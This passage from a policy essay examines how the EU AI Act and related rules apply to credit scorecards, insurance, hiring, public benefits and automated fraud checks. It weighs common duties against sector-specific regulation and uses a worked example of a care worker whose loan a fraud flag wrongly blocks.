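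The Association of German Banks welcomed the exclusion, arguing that regression has very limited capacity to learn, that anyone can reproduce its results, and that it therefore doesn't pose the risks the Act is meant to address. *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), from the consultancy Advisense, says that a model with fixed weights and hand-picked variables is probably outside the definition, but that one which selects its own variables or periodically recalibrates its weights may be inside.

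*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, reads the same guidelines the opposite way. It says the exclusion covers regression that helps to optimise how a system runs, not regression that makes decisions about people. It also rejects the Commission's view that long use is a sign that a method is only basic data processing, arguing that a method's age should be irrelevant. The preamble to the Act says that a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and a credit score is plainly a model.

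ICCL has the better argument about the purpose of the Act. The banks are right that a scorecard is easier to inspect than a complex machine learning model, but wrong data or an unsuitable model can harm an applicant under either. Either method would have rejected the nurse whose income was mistyped. For now, though, the Commission appears to support the banks' reading. Even Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies and lobbied for a narrow definition, concedes that the position of long-established statistical models can be open to interpretation.

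On the banks' reading, the EU's AI Act would cover a generative AI system that assesses borrowers but not a statistical scorecard. The American guidance on model risk does almost the reverse, covering the scorecard and leaving out generative AI. A minimum-income rule set by instinct probably falls outside both. The applicant's right to human review under the EU's consumer credit directive doesn't depend on whether the system counts as AI.

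### Insurance, hiring and public benefits

In health insurance, a system may estimate a person's risk to decide whether to offer cover, what to exclude and how much to charge. The AI Act treats this as high-risk, along with life insurance, because losing cover can damage someone's health and livelihood. Private insurers must also make an Article 27 assessment. For both kinds of insurance, a system that only sets prices counts as high-risk, although one that only sets interest rates on loans doesn't. The high-risk category excludes car and home insurance but includes life insurance that pays off a mortgage if the borrower dies, so a couple buying a house may be assessed by two high-risk systems. Refusing to pay for treatment raises a harder problem than refusing cover, because if an insurer wrongly refuses an urgent operation, a successful appeal three weeks later may be worthless. A doctor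 may also know something that the claim form omits. These are reasons for a medical decision before any refusal, but a similar review before refusing a small loan is much harder to justify.

In hiring, a system may rank candidates or reject them before anyone reads their applications. The Act lists recruitment and selection systems as high-risk, so employers must assign trained overseers and tell candidates that such a system is in use. But most private employers don't have to make the Article 27 assessment that lenders and health insurers do, and the six properties don't obviously explain this difference. Employers also have the selective labels problem, because they never see how rejected candidates would have performed. A lender can grant one more loan after an appeal, but an employer that has filled the job usually can't hire a second person. Appeals therefore help less in hiring than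 in credit, which makes testing the system before use even more important.

In public benefits, a system may help decide whether someone qualifies for support that pays their rent, and a claimant can't apply elsewhere if the authority gets it wrong. Public authorities must make the Article 27 assessment and register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and they may not use one that its provider hasn't registered. The draft guidelines exempt some supporting tools, such as one that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided the handler personally reviews the relevant information in the reports. If a handler has 60 cases a day and reads only the summaries, that condition isn't met in practice, and the handler may miss information that the claim depends on.

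### Common duties or sector rules

Some people would give everyone the same basic rights whenever an automated system makes an important decision about them. Others would leave each sector to write its own rules.

The exclusions in the AI Act are good evidence for common duties across products, purposes and sectors. An owner who guarantees her company's loan, a borrower offered a ruinous interest rate and a buyer whose house the software undervalues can all suffer serious harm that the Act's entry on credit doesn't cover. Each exclusion also invites legal disputes and gives developers a reason to describe their products so that they qualify for it. Rules for a single sector have gaps too, such as the $30 billion threshold in the American model guidance. The European Banking Federation also argues for "same activity, same risks, same rules", because different authorities might supervise the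 same kind of credit scoring at different companies. Banks have an interest in their competitors facing the same rules, but applicants also benefit if their rights don't depend on who lends to them.

Sector rules can address the specific problems that arise in each field. A banking supervisor can ask for defaults by score range, and a health regulator can require a reviewer with medical training. A duty that covers both sectors has to be vaguer. Colorado's law, which covers credit, jobs and housing together, requires human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the state had to write further rules to explain the phrase. Existing supervisors also have examiners, records and powers that a new authority would take years to build.

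### A fraud flag that blocks a loan

Suppose a care worker applies to the hypothetical lender for a loan. Her employer has just changed its payroll software, so her payslip has an unfamiliar layout. The lender's fraud check marks the payslip as a forgery, and the computer stops the application before it calculates a credit score.

Such mistakes are common even with a good check, because most applicants are honest. If 50 of the 10,000 monthly applications are fraudulent, and the check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, it flags 45 fraudsters and 199 honest people, so more than four in five flags are wrong. Manually reviewing all 244 would cost €7,320 a month at €30 each, less than the losses on three defaults.

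The AI Act's rules for credit scoring don't help the care worker whose loan was blocked by a fraud check, because they exempt fraud detection. The consumer credit directive might not help her either, because its right to human review applies only to creditworthiness assessments, and the lender can argue that it never began one. Article 22 of the GDPR is more promising, because it applies to automated decisions in every sector and a blocked loan can affect her as much as a refused one.

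The exception's boundary is also unclear. The Commission's draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. A model that looks for people who borrow with no intention of repaying measures willingness, so it is arguably a credit assessment, but the lender will call it a fraud check. Two developers could sell nearly identical models under different names and owe their customers very different protection.

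A common duty could also require too much explanation. Telling the care worker exactly which feature of her payslip raised suspicion would also tell a forger what to change. A message such as "We couldn't verify your payslip; please send a bank statement or ask your employer to confirm your salary" gives her a way forward without helping a forger much. Deciding how much to reveal takes knowledge of fraud that a general law on automated decisions won't contain.

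For an applicant whose loan has been stopped by an automated check, the best arrangement combines a short common rule with sector rules. The common rule would entitle her to know that the check had stopped her loan, to send evidence, and to have it reviewed by someone with authority to restart the application. Sector rules would set the deadline, the wording of the notice, and whether the lender may share its suspicion with other lenders before a person has confirmed it. The limit on sharing matters a great deal, because a mistaken suspicion that delays one loan can lead every other lender to refuse her.

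The audit also needs a lending specialist. Each month, the check misses five fraudsters among the 9,756 applications it doesn't flag. A random sample of 300 of those files would have only about a 14% chance of including any of the five. A specialist would start with the borrowers who never made a payment.
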